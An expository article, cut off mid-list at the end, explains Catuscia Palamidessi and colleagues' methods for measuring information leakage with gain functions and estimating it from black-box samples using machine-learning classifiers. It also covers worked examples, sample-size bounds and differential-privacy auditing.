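# Catuscia Palamidessi's work on measuring information leakage and building obfuscation mechanisms with machine learning

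## What it means for a system to leak, and how leakage is measured

Catuscia Palamidessi is a computer scientist who studies privacy and how information flows through programs. According to École Polytechnique's *short cv*, she has been Director of Research at Inria Saclay, part of France's national computing research institute, since 2002. In *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020), she, Marco Romanelli, Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and Pablo Piantanida trained classifiers to estimate how much a system reveals about secret data when an analyst can see only its inputs and outputs. In *Optimal Obfuscation Mechanisms via Machine Learning* (2019), she, Romanelli and Chatzikokolakis trained two neural networks against each other to produce noise that hides who a person is while keeping location data useful.

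Both papers belong to quantitative information flow, a field that measures how much a system reveals about secret data. For example, a password checker might compare characters one at a time and stop at the first mismatch. It takes slightly longer when more characters at the start of the attempt are correct, so anyone who can time it precisely learns something about the password.

### The adversary with one guess

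The sensitive value, here the password, is the secret, $X$. What the adversary sees, here the response time, is the observable, $Y$. The prior, $\pi$, gives the probability of each secret before the adversary observes anything. The channel, $C$, is a table with a row for each secret and a column for each observable. The entry $C_{xy}$ is the probability of observable $y$ when the secret is $x$. If all the rows are identical, the system leaks nothing, because the probability of each observable doesn't depend on the secret.

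The simplest adversary wants the exact secret and has one try. With nothing to go on but the prior, the best choice is the most probable secret, and the chance of success is $\max_x \pi_x$. After seeing $y$, the best choice is the secret with the largest value of $\pi_x C_{xy}$. Adding up over all observables gives the Bayes vulnerability:

$$V(\pi, C) = \sum_y \max_x \pi_x C_{xy}$$

The Bayes error is one minus the Bayes vulnerability. Bayes leakage compares vulnerability after observation with vulnerability before it, as a ratio or a difference.

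A small case shows how the measure behaves. A patient is healthy with probability 3/4 and ill with probability 1/4. A test reads "high" for 40% of healthy people and 80% of ill people. Multiplying the prior by the channel gives the probability of each combination:

| | Reads "high" | Reads "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 |
| Ill | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 |

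"Healthy" has the larger entry in both columns, so the adversary guesses "healthy" whatever the reading and is right with probability 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75, the same as without the test. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and their difference is 0, so there is no Bayes leakage.

This result is odd because the test clearly gives information about the patient. A high reading raises the probability of illness from 25% to 40%, and a low one cuts it to 10%. Mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the secret, is about 0.09 bits here, so it does reflect the change. But as Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) note in *F-BLEAU*, mutual information corresponds to an attacker who can make unlimited guesses, and two programs with nearly the same mutual information can differ enormously in how much they help an attacker who has only one guess. The odd result for the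 patient has a different cause, the assumption that every correct guess is worth the same.

### Gain functions

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, a group that included Palamidessi, dropped that assumption. They describe an adversary by a set of possible guesses $w$, which need not be secrets themselves, and a gain function $g(w, x)$, which gives the reward for guess $w$ when the secret is $x$. The prior g-vulnerability is the expected reward of the best guess made blind:

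$$V_g(\pi) = \max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, g(w, x)$$

The posterior g-vulnerability lets the adversary choose afresh after each observable:

$$V_g(\pi, C) = \sum_y \max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, C_{xy}\, g(w, x)$$

The g-leakage is either multiplicative, $V_g(\pi, C) / V_g(\pi)$, or additive, $V_g(\pi, C) - V_g(\pi)$. If the gain function is 1 for guessing the exact secret and 0 otherwise, $V_g$ equals the Bayes vulnerability.

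Suppose a correct guess of "ill" is worth 4, a correct guess of "healthy" is worth 1, and a wrong guess is worth nothing, as might be the case for an insurer looking for costly customers. Without the test, guessing "healthy" has an expected gain of 0.75 and guessing "ill" has an expected gain of 4 × 0.25 = 1.00, so the adversary guesses "ill" and the prior g-vulnerability is 1.00. After a high reading, "ill" is still the better guess, contributing 4 × 0.20 = 0.80 to the expected gain, against 0.30 for "healthy". After a low reading, "healthy" is better, contributing 0.45 against 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 for "ill". The posterior g-vulnerability is 0.80 + 0.45 = 1.25. The same test now leaks, by a factor of 1.25 or a difference of 0.25, because a low reading changes this adversary's guess, whereas no reading changed the first adversary's guess.

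Other adversaries can be modeled by changing only $g$. If the adversary has $k$ tries, a guess is a set of $k$ secrets, and the gain is 1 if the set contains the true secret. If an approximate guess is good enough, the gain can depend on distance, and Palamidessi's lecture slides at École Polytechnique use $g(w, x) = 1 - \mathrm{dist}(w, x)$. With distances scaled from 0 to 1, a guess that misses a location by a tenth of the maximum distance has a gain of 0.9. If the adversary wants part of a secret, a guess is a string of leading bits, and the gain is 1 if those bits match.

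Which of two systems leaks more can depend on how many guesses the adversary gets and whether wrong guesses are penalized. The slides compare two channels that each take a random 64-bit number as input. Channel A overwrites the last three bits and releases the rest. Channel B releases the whole number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise outputs a constant. An adversary with one guess succeeds about one time in eight against either channel, so their Bayes leakage is about the same. With eight guesses, the adversary always succeeds against A by trying all eight candidates, but still succeeds only about one time in eight against B. If wrong guesses are penalized and the adversary may decline to guess, B leaks more, because one time in eight the adversary knows the number for certain, whereas any guess against A is wrong seven times in eight.

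An analyst therefore has to specify what the adversary knows and wants, and may be mistaken about both. The Bayes capacity, which is the largest multiplicative Bayes leakage over all priors, partly addresses this problem. It is an upper bound on multiplicative g-leakage for every prior and every gain function without negative rewards. For the patient's test, the worst prior is an even one, under which the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a factor of 1.4. The insurer's 1.25 is below this bound, as the figure for any other such adversary would be. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) uses the bound to analyse local differential privacy, in which software randomises each person's data before releasing them. However, computing the bound requires knowing the channel, and the result can be far above what a particular adversary gains.

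All these quantities are averages over observables, and the result of a single run can be quite different. After a high reading, the one-guess adversary's chance of being right falls from 0.75 to 0.60, and after a low one it rises to 0.90. Subtracting the earlier chance from the later one would give the high reading a negative leakage, even though the adversary has learnt something from it. In *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) propose a definition for single runs that avoids this problem by separating what the adversary believes from the baseline that determines success. Palamidessi and her co-authors estimate the average quantities.

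### When the channel is unknown

All the formulas above require knowing the channel, which is often unknown. The program may be too complex to analyse, or it may depend on hardware timing or other factors that the analyst cannot model. The system is then a black box, and the analyst has only samples, each pairing a secret with the observable it produced.

The traditional, frequentist method estimates $C_{xy}$ by counting the samples in which $x$ occurs with $y$ and dividing by the number in which $x$ occurs. The analyst puts these fractions into the formula for the Bayes vulnerability in place of the true probabilities. The fractions converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows, so the method is sound in the limit.

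When an observable hasn't appeared in the samples, a classifier built on counts can do no better than guess the secret with the highest prior. If a system has 10,000 equally likely observables, about 37% of them will still be missing after 10,000 samples, and 5% after 30,000. Cherubin and colleagues approximate the resulting error estimate as a weighted average of the true Bayes error and the error of guessing from the prior alone, where the weight on the latter is the share of observables still missing. This estimate makes the system look safer than it is. If the observable is continuous, such as an exact time, the same value may never occur twice, so counting doesn't work.

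### Nearest neighbours in place of counts

F-BLEAU, a tool that Cherubin and colleagues built, relies on the fact that an adversary's task of guessing a secret from an observable is equivalent to a classifier's task of predicting a label from data. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could reach. An analyst can therefore estimate it by training a classifier on some of the samples and measuring its error on the rest. If the learning method is universally consistent, this estimate approaches the Bayes error as the number of samples grows, whatever the system's distribution.

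F-BLEAU uses simple classifiers. The nearest-neighbour rule finds the training observable closest to a new one and predicts the secret that produced it, with a majority vote in case of ties. This is the same as counting when the new observable already appears in the training samples, and it also gives a prediction when the observable does not. If the number of possible observables is finite, all of them eventually appear in the samples, so the rule comes to agree with counting and converges as counting does. For continuous observables, the tool uses a vote among the $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ grows with the number of samples, but more slowly.

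Cherubin and colleagues tested the rules on artificial systems whose true Bayes error they could calculate, and recorded how many samples each method needed to estimate that error within a tolerance of 0.05. The last column gives the better result from two ways of setting $k$.

| System | Counting | Nearest neighbour | $k$ nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric noise, light: 100 secrets, 10,000 observables | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
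| Geometric noise, heavy: 100 secrets, 10,000 observables | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| "Spiky": 2 secrets, 10,000 observables | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

The first system is close to ideal for the method. Its secrets lie 100 positions apart on a line of 10,000, and the noise, whose probability falls off exponentially with distance, rarely moves an observable more than a few dozen positions from its source. A new observable almost certainly comes from the same secret as its neighbours, so the rule needs little more than a few samples from each secret, whereas counting needs samples of the observables themselves. In the second system the noise spreads five times as far, and the observables of neighbouring secrets overlap. A single neighbour then no longer reliably indicates the secret, and the hundredfold reduction in samples disappears, though a vote among several neighbours still cuts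 the number of samples by more than half.

Cherubin and colleagues designed the Spiky system to make nearest neighbours fail. Its observables form a ring in which even positions come from one secret and odd positions from the other, so the closest neighbour of a missing observable usually points to the wrong secret. This explains the counts in the table. The true Bayes error is zero, and counting is right half the time on a missing observable, so its error drops to 0.05 once only a tenth of the observables are missing. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong nearly every time on a missing observable, so it reaches the same error only when about a twentieth are missing. Real systems are seldom this unfavourable to nearest neighbours, but no estimator is fastest on all of them, so F-BLEAU runs both methods side by side and keeps whichever converges sooner.

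The gain was smaller on real data than in the best artificial case, but still decisive. Cherubin and colleagues took check-ins in San Francisco from the social network Gowalla, divided the area into 400 cells that served as the secrets, and added noise so that the reported location could be any of 115,600 smaller cells. With 75,000 training samples, neither counting nor the single nearest neighbour came within 10% of the true Bayes error. The $k$-neighbour rule came within 5% after 19,948 samples at the lightest of three noise levels and 55,480 at the heaviest. The true leakage at the heaviest level, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the Bayes ratio, was 1.99 bits. F-BLEAU estimated 1.86 bits, and leakiEst, an earlier tool based on counting, estimated 2.59.

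A second comparison with leakiEst is harder to interpret. Some European passports once took measurably different times to answer a replayed message, which let an eavesdropper recognise a particular passport, and researchers had proposed padding the response times to hide this. In two cases leakiEst found no evidence of leakage in the padded times, while F-BLEAU's classifiers told the passports apart with 51% and 54% accuracy, where random guessing would achieve 50%. Cherubin and colleagues take this as leakage that leakiEst missed. But there were only about 1,000 timings, and F-BLEAU gives no confidence intervals. With so few samples, the one-point excess over guessing could easily be luck, though the four-point excess is better evidence of leakage.

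F-BLEAU's narrower limit is that it estimates only the Bayes error and quantities derived from it, which assume an attacker who wants the exact secret in one guess and values all secrets alike. Even with unlimited samples from the patient's test, it would report a Bayes error of 0.25, the same as for blind guessing, and therefore no leakage. It does not cover the insurer who gains 25% from the reading, or attackers who have several tries or can use near misses. Romanelli and Palamidessi set out to cover these attackers by altering the training data to reflect the gain function before training a classifier.

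## How to estimate leakage with a classifier

The method starts from another way of describing g-vulnerability. Suppose $f$ is any rule that picks a guess for each observable. Its expected gain is the average of $g(f(y), x)$ over the pairs of secrets and observables that the system produces, and the posterior g-vulnerability is the largest expected gain that any rule can achieve. An analyst can therefore estimate it by finding a good rule and measuring what the rule gains, without estimating the channel at all. Romanelli and Palamidessi do this in five steps:

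1. State the adversary as a gain function, by listing the possible guesses and the reward for each one under each secret.
2. Collect pairs of secrets and observables from the system, and set some of them aside.
3. Transform the other pairs into a training set whose labels are guesses instead of secrets, with guesses that earn more appearing more often.
4. Train an ordinary classifier to predict the guess from the observable.
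5. Run the classifier on the observables in the pairs set aside, look up what each guess earns against the true secret, and take the average.

The average estimates the posterior g-vulnerability. To calculate g-leakage, the analyst also needs the prior g-vulnerability. If the prior distribution over secrets is unknown, the analyst can estimate it from how often each secret appears in the samples.

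Most of this is standard machine learning, but the third step is new. It may seem roundabout, since the analyst could apparently train the classifier to maximise the gain directly.

### Why the gain can't be the training loss

A neural network learns by making many small changes to its weights, each in the direction that reduces a quantity called the loss. The training algorithm needs the derivative of the loss to find that direction. Suppose a network scores "ill" at 0.60 and "healthy" at 0.40, and so guesses "ill". A small change in the weights might raise the first score to 0.61, but the guess and the gain stay the same. The derivative of the gain is therefore zero, so the algorithm has no direction to follow. At the point where the guess switches, the gain jumps and has no derivative.

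Ordinary classification has the same difficulty, because the number of errors also changes in jumps. The usual solution is to train on cross-entropy, a smooth loss that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Cross-entropy requires a correct label for each example, which the transformation supplies even when the gain function rewards several guesses for the same secret by different amounts.

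For networks that output probabilities, the analyst could instead weight each guess's reward by the probability the network assigns to it and train on the total, which is smooth. However, this requires a special loss and doesn't work for nearest-neighbour rules, which don't minimise a loss. Changing the data doesn't alter the learning algorithm, so the analyst can use any classifier that is good at ordinary classification.

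### Copying samples in proportion to the gain

The first transformation, data pre-processing, needs only a set of samples. For each training pair $(x, y)$ and each possible guess $w$, the analyst adds $g(w, x)$ copies of $(w, y)$ to a new training set.

Take the patient's test and the insurer who values a correct "ill" at 4 and a correct "healthy" at 1, and suppose that 100 samples occur in exactly the expected proportions:

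| Condition and reading | Samples | Copies of each | Pairs in the new training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, low | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Healthy, high | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Ill, low | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Ill, high | 20 | 4 | 80 |

The new set has 175 pairs. Among those with a low reading, 45 are labeled "healthy" and 20 "ill", so the best classifier predicts "healthy". Among those with a high reading, 80 are labeled "ill" and 30 "healthy", so it predicts "ill". It is right on 125 of the 175 pairs. Multiplying this share by 1.75, the factor by which the set grew, gives the posterior g-vulnerability, 1.75 × 125/175 = 1.25.

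A classifier trained on the original 100 samples would always predict "healthy" and earn an average of 0.75, less than the insurer can earn without the test.

Theorem 4.1 proves that the calculation works for every prior and channel, and for every gain function without negative values that rewards at least one guess the adversary could make. Define the weight of a guess and an observable as

$$\xi(w, y) = \sum_x \pi_x\, C_{xy}\, g(w, x)$$

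and let $\alpha$ be the sum of these weights over all guesses and observables. Dividing every weight by $\alpha$ gives a probability distribution over pairs $(w, y)$, and this is the distribution that the copied training set approximates. Write $\tau$ for its prior over guesses and $E$ for its channel from guesses to observables. The theorem states that

$$V_g(\pi, C) = \alpha \cdot V(\tau, E)$$

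where $V$ is the Bayes vulnerability. The proof takes only a line or two. The g-vulnerability is $\sum_y \max_w \xi(w, y)$, and the Bayes vulnerability of the new distribution is the same sum with each term divided by $\alpha$. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which guess has the largest weight for a given observable, so the best rule for the ordinary classification problem is also the adversary's best rule. If a learning method approaches the Bayes error on the new distribution, the gain of the rule it learns therefore approaches the g-vulnerability of the original system.

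Some gain functions include fractions or negative values. If the gains are fractions, the analyst can multiply them all by a common factor to get whole numbers, which multiplies the g-vulnerability by the same factor. Gains of 0.9 and 0.25, for instance, become 18 and 5 when multiplied by 20. The analyst has to round irrational gains first. If wrong guesses carry penalties, the analyst can remove the negative values by adding the same constant to every gain. This raises the g-vulnerability by that constant, which the analyst subtracts at the end. Both changes enlarge the training set, especially the second, because every guess may then need copies for every sample. Software that accepts a weight for each training pair avoids the problem, because a weight of 18 has the same effect on the loss as 18 copies.

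The analyst has to set aside the test samples before making copies, because otherwise copies of one sample could end up in both the training and test sets. The 175 pairs also contain no more information than the 100 samples they came from, which matters when the classifier takes a vote among the $k$ nearest neighbours. If each sample has 20 copies and $k$ is 10, all ten votes may come from a single sample, so $k$ has to grow with the number of copies.

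### Drawing the guess first

The second transformation, channel pre-processing, works in the opposite order. The analyst starts with a guess, picks a secret that would reward it, and runs the system on that secret:

1. Draw a guess $w$ with probability $\tau_w = \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_x \pi_x\, g(w, x)$, where $\beta$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Draw a secret $x$ with probability $R_{wx}$, which is proportional to $\pi_x\, g(w, x)$.
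3. Give $x$ to the system, observe $y$, and record the pair $(w, y)$.

Suppose an adversary has two tries at guessing one of ten equally likely secrets. Each guess is then one of 45 possible pairs. The analyst draws a pair at random, say {3, 7}, flips a coin to choose between 3 and 7, runs the system on the chosen secret, and labels the result {3, 7}. For the insurer, the analyst would test ill patients four times in seven, although only a quarter of patients are ill.

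The first two steps use the prior and the gain function but not the channel, so the analyst can carry them out on a black box. Together with the third, they amount to a new channel $RC$, which takes guesses as its input. Theorem 4.2 states that

$$V_g(\pi, C) = \beta \cdot V(\tau, RC)$$

The reason is much the same as before. The probability of recording the pair $(w, y)$ is $\sum_x \pi_x\, g(w, x)\, C_{xy} / \beta = \xi(w, y)/\beta$. Since each row of the channel sums to one, $\beta = \alpha$. The two transformations therefore have the same target distribution of guesses and observables, and differ only in how they sample from it.

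The pairs for the final measurement still have to come from the system running under its real prior. If the analyst measured the insurer's gain on a group in which four in seven patients were ill, the estimate would be too high.

### Which transformation to use

Often the analyst has only a file of past inputs and outputs and must use data pre-processing, because channel pre-processing requires feeding chosen secrets into the system.

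When both data and channel pre-processing are possible, the choice depends mostly on the gain function. Data pre-processing copies samples, so large or finely graded gains can make the training set very big, whereas with channel pre-processing the analyst decides how many pairs to generate. When the gains are small whole numbers, Romanelli and Palamidessi expect data pre-processing to be more accurate, because channel pre-processing adds noise by drawing secrets at random. For example, with two tries, data pre-processing counts a sample from secret 3 equally towards all nine pairs that contain 3, but channel pre-processing counts each run of the system towards only one pair, chosen at random.

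### Four experiments

Romanelli and Palamidessi tested the method on four systems with neural networks and nearest neighbours, and compared both with counting. The programs for running the experiments are in a public code repository, *LEAVESrepo/leaves*.

In one artificial system, ten equally likely secrets lie 1,000 positions apart among 16,000 possible observables. Random noise moves the observable away from its secret by 500 positions on average. An adversary with two guesses does best by naming the two secrets closest to the observable. For the six secrets in the middle, this succeeds when the noise is less than 1,000 positions, which has a probability of $1 - e^{-2}$, or 0.865. For the two secrets at each end, the adversary can miss on one side only, so the probability is 0.932. The average over all ten secrets is 0.892, which is the true g-vulnerability for this adversary. Two blind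 guesses succeed with probability 0.2, so the system leaks by a factor of about 4.5.

With training sets of 10,000 to 50,000 samples, the classifiers estimated this value more accurately than counting did. In the middle of the range, each observable appears about once in 10,000 samples, so at the smallest size many observables never appear and many others appear once. A single occurrence suggests one secret but provides no information for choosing the second. A classifier can also use nearby observables. Hundreds of them carry nearly the same information, because moving ten positions changes the probability of an observable under any one secret by only about 2%.

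Copying turns each sample here into nine training pairs, one for each guess that contains the secret. By Theorem 4.1, even a perfect classifier is right on only 0.892/9 of these pairs, or about 10%, because the same observable has nine labels. Low accuracy therefore doesn't show that training failed, and the measure to use is the average gain on the held-out samples.

A more realistic experiment used Gowalla check-ins from San Francisco, again with 400 cells as the secrets. A privacy mechanism replaced each true cell with a reported one, and the adversary tried to guess the true cell. The gain function gave 4 for the right cell, 2 for a cell sharing a side with it, 1 for cells slightly further away and 0 for all others. When the true cell is in the interior, one cell is worth 4, four are worth 2 and eight are worth 1, so copying turns each such sample into 20 training pairs.

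Counting was competitive with the classifiers in this experiment. The reported location was also one of 400 cells, so a moderate number of samples covers the common cells many times over and leaves few gaps for a classifier to fill. Counting failed in Cherubin and colleagues' version, which had 115,600 possible reported cells. The comparison suggests that the number of observables matters much more than whether the data are real or artificial. It also supports computing both kinds of estimate, as F-BLEAU does.

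**A histogram of heart patients.** In the third system, a hospital publishes the number of patients at each severity grade, from 0 to 4, in a heart-disease dataset of 303 patients, after adding random noise to every count. The noise provides differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's data can change the probability of any output by no more than a fixed factor. The adversary wants to learn about a single patient, and a correct guess counts for more if the condition is serious.

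The observable is now a list of five noisy counts. If each count can plausibly take ten values, there are 100,000 possible lists, and most of them will never appear in the samples. The classifiers again did better than counting. But Romanelli and Palamidessi contradict themselves on which transformation did better. When they describe the experiment, they give data pre-processing a slight advantage, but they later imply that channel pre-processing did better. So we can't tell from this experiment whether the extra noise in channel pre-processing matters in practice.

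The last system is a password checker that compares a 128-bit attempt with the stored password one bit at a time and stops at the first mismatch. It adds a random delay to hide where it stopped, and reports the time in one of 128 steps. The adversary already knows the first six bits and wants the seventh. An attempt that starts with those six bits stops at position seven if its seventh bit is wrong and continues to position eight or beyond if it is correct, so without the delay the time would reveal the bit with certainty.

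This case shows why the gain function is needed. There are $2^{122}$ passwords that begin with the six known bits. With 128 possible observables, the chance of guessing the whole password in one try can rise from $2^{-122}$ to $2^{-115}$ at most, so an estimate of the Bayes error would be indistinguishable from 1 however much the checker leaked. Yet an attacker who can learn one bit at a time will eventually recover the whole password. With a gain of 1 for the correct seventh bit and 0 otherwise, the problem becomes a choice between two labels. Exactly one label has a gain of 1 for each password, so copying leaves the training set the same size.

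The password checker is a less demanding test of the classifiers because they have little to improve on over simple counting. Samples almost never repeat a password, but an analyst can group them by the password's seventh bit and count how often each time occurs. The resulting table has two rows and 128 columns, and 10,000 samples would be enough to fill it well for any time that is at all likely.

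### Choosing the classifier

The two theorems guarantee that the transformed problem has the right answer, but they don't show how to find a classifier that gets close to it with limited data. A network that is too small can't represent the best rule, while one that is too large or trained for too long may memorise chance patterns in the training set and do worse on new observables. The best settings depend on the system, and Romanelli and Palamidessi used different ones for different experiments.

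An analyst can compare networks without knowing the true leakage. The g-vulnerability is the maximum expected gain over all guessing rules, so of two networks, the one with the higher expected gain is closer to it. In practice, the analyst trains several networks of different sizes, measures the average gain of each on held-out samples, and keeps the best. The comparison can also include nearest-neighbour rules with various values of $k$. Average gain is a better basis for comparison than cross-entropy, because a network can assign poor probabilities and still rank the right guess first, and only the guess affects the adversary's reward.

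The samples used to choose a network should be different from those used for the final estimate. If twenty networks are equally good, their measured gains will still vary by chance, and the highest will probably overstate that network's true gain. The analyst therefore needs three sets of samples, one to train the candidates, one to choose among them, and one to measure the chosen network's gain. Only the training set goes through the transformation.

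## What a leakage estimate can prove in a privacy audit

A leakage estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The classifier may guess less well than the best possible rule, and its average gain on a limited number of test samples may differ from its expected gain. Romanelli and Palamidessi bound these errors separately. If $V(f)$ is the expected gain of the trained rule $f$ and $\hat V(f)$ is its average gain on the test samples, then

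$$V_g - \hat V(f) = \underbrace{V_g - V(f)}_{\text{shortfall}} + \underbrace{V(f) - \hat V(f)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

The shortfall is never negative, because no rule's expected gain exceeds $V_g$. The sampling error can have either sign.

### How many samples the guarantees require

Corollary 3.4 gives sample sizes that are large enough for any system with finitely many observables. Let $t$ be the error the analyst will tolerate, $r$ the range of the gain function, $\sigma^2$ the largest variance of the gain under any rule, and $|H|$ the number of rules the classifier can represent. Suppose the analyst accepts a probability $p_1$ that the shortfall exceeds $t$ and a probability $p_2$ that the sampling error does. The numbers of training samples $m$ and test samples $n$ that suffice are

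$$m = \frac{8\sigma^2 + 4rt/3}{t^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{p_1} \qquad n = \frac{2\sigma^2 + 2rt/3}{t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{p_2}$$

In the experiment where the adversary has two guesses at one of ten secrets, there are 16,000 observables and 45 possible pairs of guesses. The gain is 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. For an error of 0.05 and a total failure probability of 0.05, split equally, about 935 test samples are enough. This number doesn't depend on how many observables there are or how complicated the network is.

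The training bound depends on $|H|$, the number of rules the classifier can represent. If it can represent every rule that assigns one of the 45 guesses to each of the 16,000 observables, then $|H| = 45^{16{,}000}$, and its natural logarithm is about 60,900. The bound is then about 50 million training samples, whereas Romanelli and Palamidessi used at most 50,000.

The bound is so large because it has to cover every rule and every system. Among so many rules, a bad one could by luck have the highest average gain on the training data. Romanelli and Palamidessi say their bounds are not tight, and the estimates in their experiments were usually far more accurate than the theory indicates. The bound also assumes that training finds the rule with the highest average gain on the training samples, but training a neural network may not find it.

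The proof also has a gap, because it allows the shortfall and the sampling error to reach 0.05 each, so together they could reach 0.10. Halving the tolerance for each closes the gap but raises the requirements to about 3,600 test samples and 198 million training samples.

The test bound is the useful one in practice because it holds for any rule the analyst fixes before looking at the test samples. With the 50,000 test samples in this experiment, the sampling error is below about 0.006 with 95% probability, but there is no comparable guarantee for the shortfall.

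### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

A better learning method can't solve this problem for every system. Cherubin and colleagues explain why with David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem, which concerns predictions for observables that are missing from the training data. If all possible systems are weighted equally, any two learning methods have the same average expected error on these observables, even if one guesses at random. This is because the observables in the training data then carry no information about the missing ones.

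With 10,000 samples and 16,000 equally likely observables, about 54% of the observables have not appeared, and no method can guarantee good guesses on them for every system. The bound of 50 million is consistent with the theorem because it allows more than 3,000 samples per observable, which leaves almost none unseen. A continuous observable always has unseen values. Universal consistency still guarantees that the estimate eventually becomes accurate, but not by any particular number of samples.

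Despite the theorem, a method can still do well on the systems people build. Response times and noisy locations usually vary smoothly, and nearest-neighbour rules make use of this. But an auditor who has only samples can't confirm that the system is also smooth where there are none.

### A lower bound on leakage

The shortfall is never negative, so an auditor can show a leak by finding any rule whose expected gain exceeds what the adversary could achieve without the observable.

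The auditor still has to allow for sampling error. For gains between 0 and 1, a standard margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\gamma)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of test samples and $\gamma$ is the accepted probability of failure. With 50,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.006. If a classifier in the two-guess experiment scored 0.85, the auditor could conclude with that confidence that the g-vulnerability is at least 0.844, far above the 0.2 for two blind guesses, and so that the system leaks.

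A low leakage estimate doesn't show that a system is safe. Suppose a program adds random padding to a secret bit, encrypts the result under a fixed key and outputs the ciphertext. Each ciphertext corresponds to only one value of the bit, so the Bayes vulnerability is 1. But if the encryption is secure, any classifier trained on a feasible number of samples will be right about half the time. The estimate would appear to converge to 0.5, even though an adversary who obtained the key could read every bit.

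Ordinary systems show a milder version of this problem. In the two-guess experiment, Romanelli and Palamidessi found that a network with no hidden layers performed much worse than one with three. They also estimated the Bayes error for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the image as the observable and the digit as the secret. A convolutional network, which is suited to images, had a lower error than a fully connected network with more than twice as many parameters. In both cases, an auditor who used only the weaker network would have underestimated the leakage.

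Trying several networks and keeping the best reduces the shortfall, but the best network's score is a valid lower bound only if it is measured on fresh test samples. If 20 classifiers are each right half the time and their sampling errors are independent, the best score on 1,000 test samples will be about 0.03 too high on average.

### Rare events

Romanelli and Palamidessi describe a case where their method would probably miss a serious leak. A password checker reports only whether an attempt succeeded, and success is so rare that it never appears in the training samples. The estimated vulnerability is then 0, which is accurate enough for the Bayes vulnerability because its true value is negligible. But if the gain function rewards success enormously, the true g-vulnerability may be large.

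For example, suppose success occurs once in a million runs and is worth 10 million to the adversary, so it contributes 10 to the expected gain. A set of 50,000 test samples has a 95% chance of containing no successes, and then the estimate misses this contribution. If the set contains one success and the classifier guesses correctly, the estimated contribution is 200. The bound in Corollary 3.4 still applies, but it grows with the range and variance of the gain. Estimating the contribution to within 1 would take about 900 million test samples.

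### From a success rate to epsilon

The same reasoning applies to audits of differential privacy. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. With privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, the probability of any output can differ between neighbours by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$.

Suppose the secret is which of two neighbouring datasets the mechanism used, and both are equally likely. Whatever the output, the odds in favour of either dataset are at most $e^\varepsilon$ to 1. The adversary's success rate $s$ is therefore at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, which rearranges to

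$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If a classifier is right on 70% of 50,000 test samples, the 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy is 0.694, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.82. A developer who claimed $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for this mechanism would be wrong. Accuracy near 50% would not confirm the claim, because a better classifier might exist and the guarantee has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those the auditor didn't test.

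The success rate can also be close to chance when privacy fails completely. Suppose a mechanism reveals the dataset once in 1,000 runs and otherwise outputs nothing informative. The best adversary succeeds with probability 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005, which implies only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.002. Yet the mechanism satisfies no finite $\varepsilon$, because an output that reveals one dataset can never occur under the other. With 50,000 samples, the auditor couldn't distinguish 0.5005 from 0.5.

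Those samples do contain evidence of the problem, because the mechanism reveals the dataset in about 50 of them. Suppose a classifier names the first dataset only when the output reveals it, and otherwise declines to guess. In 25,000 runs on each dataset, it would correctly name the first dataset about 25 times and never name it wrongly. With 95% confidence, the ratio of the two underlying probabilities is at least 4.4, so $\varepsilon$ is at least about 1.5. The overall success rate obscures this because it averages 50 certain guesses with 49,950 random ones. A gain function that penalizes wrong guesses and lets the adversary decline to guess would reveal the problem.

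An auditor can instead measure leakage for the worst observable rather than the average. Soares and colleagues distinguish expected-case leakage from max-case leakage, and under the max-case measure this mechanism leaks everything. But samples can't give an upper limit on max-case leakage, because the worst observable may not have appeared in them.

Approximate differential privacy deals with rare events by adding a small allowance, $\delta$, to the bound on each probability. The mechanism above satisfies it with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.001$. Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026) point out in *Information Leakage Envelopes* that $\delta$ is only a lower bound on the worst-case probability that the $\varepsilon$ guarantee fails. That probability can be much larger than $\delta$, although people often interpret $\delta$ as the probability of failure.

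A guarantee that directly limits the probability of exceeding a leakage bound can fail once the output is processed, even though processing adds no information about the secret. Saeidian and colleagues measure the leakage of an output as the largest factor by which seeing it could increase the gain of any adversary with non-negative gains. In one of their examples, two rare outputs with a total probability of 0.1 each leak by a factor of 4, and two common outputs each leak by a factor of 10/9, so the chance of exceeding 10/9 is 0.1. If someone merges each rare output with a common one, both merged outputs leak by a factor of 6/5, and the chance of exceeding 10/9 rises to 1.

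Their solution, the envelope, is the smallest threshold that the mechanism's leakage exceeds with probability at most $\delta$, however its output is processed. This gives $\delta$ the meaning people often expect, but calculating the envelope requires the prior and the channel, which an auditor of a black box doesn't have.

### Auditing the whole trade-off

Recent auditors use more than a single success rate. An adversary trying to tell two datasets apart can mistake the first for the second or the second for the first, and can usually make one error less often by accepting more of the other. A trade-off curve gives the lowest possible rate of one error for each rate of the other. In f-differential privacy, the developer claims that the true curve never falls below a stated curve $f$, and the auditor looks for a point where it does.

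Askin, Dette and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting*, do this in three steps:

1. Run the mechanism on two neighbouring datasets, estimate both output distributions with smoothed histograms, and find where the estimated trade-off curve falls furthest below the claimed one.
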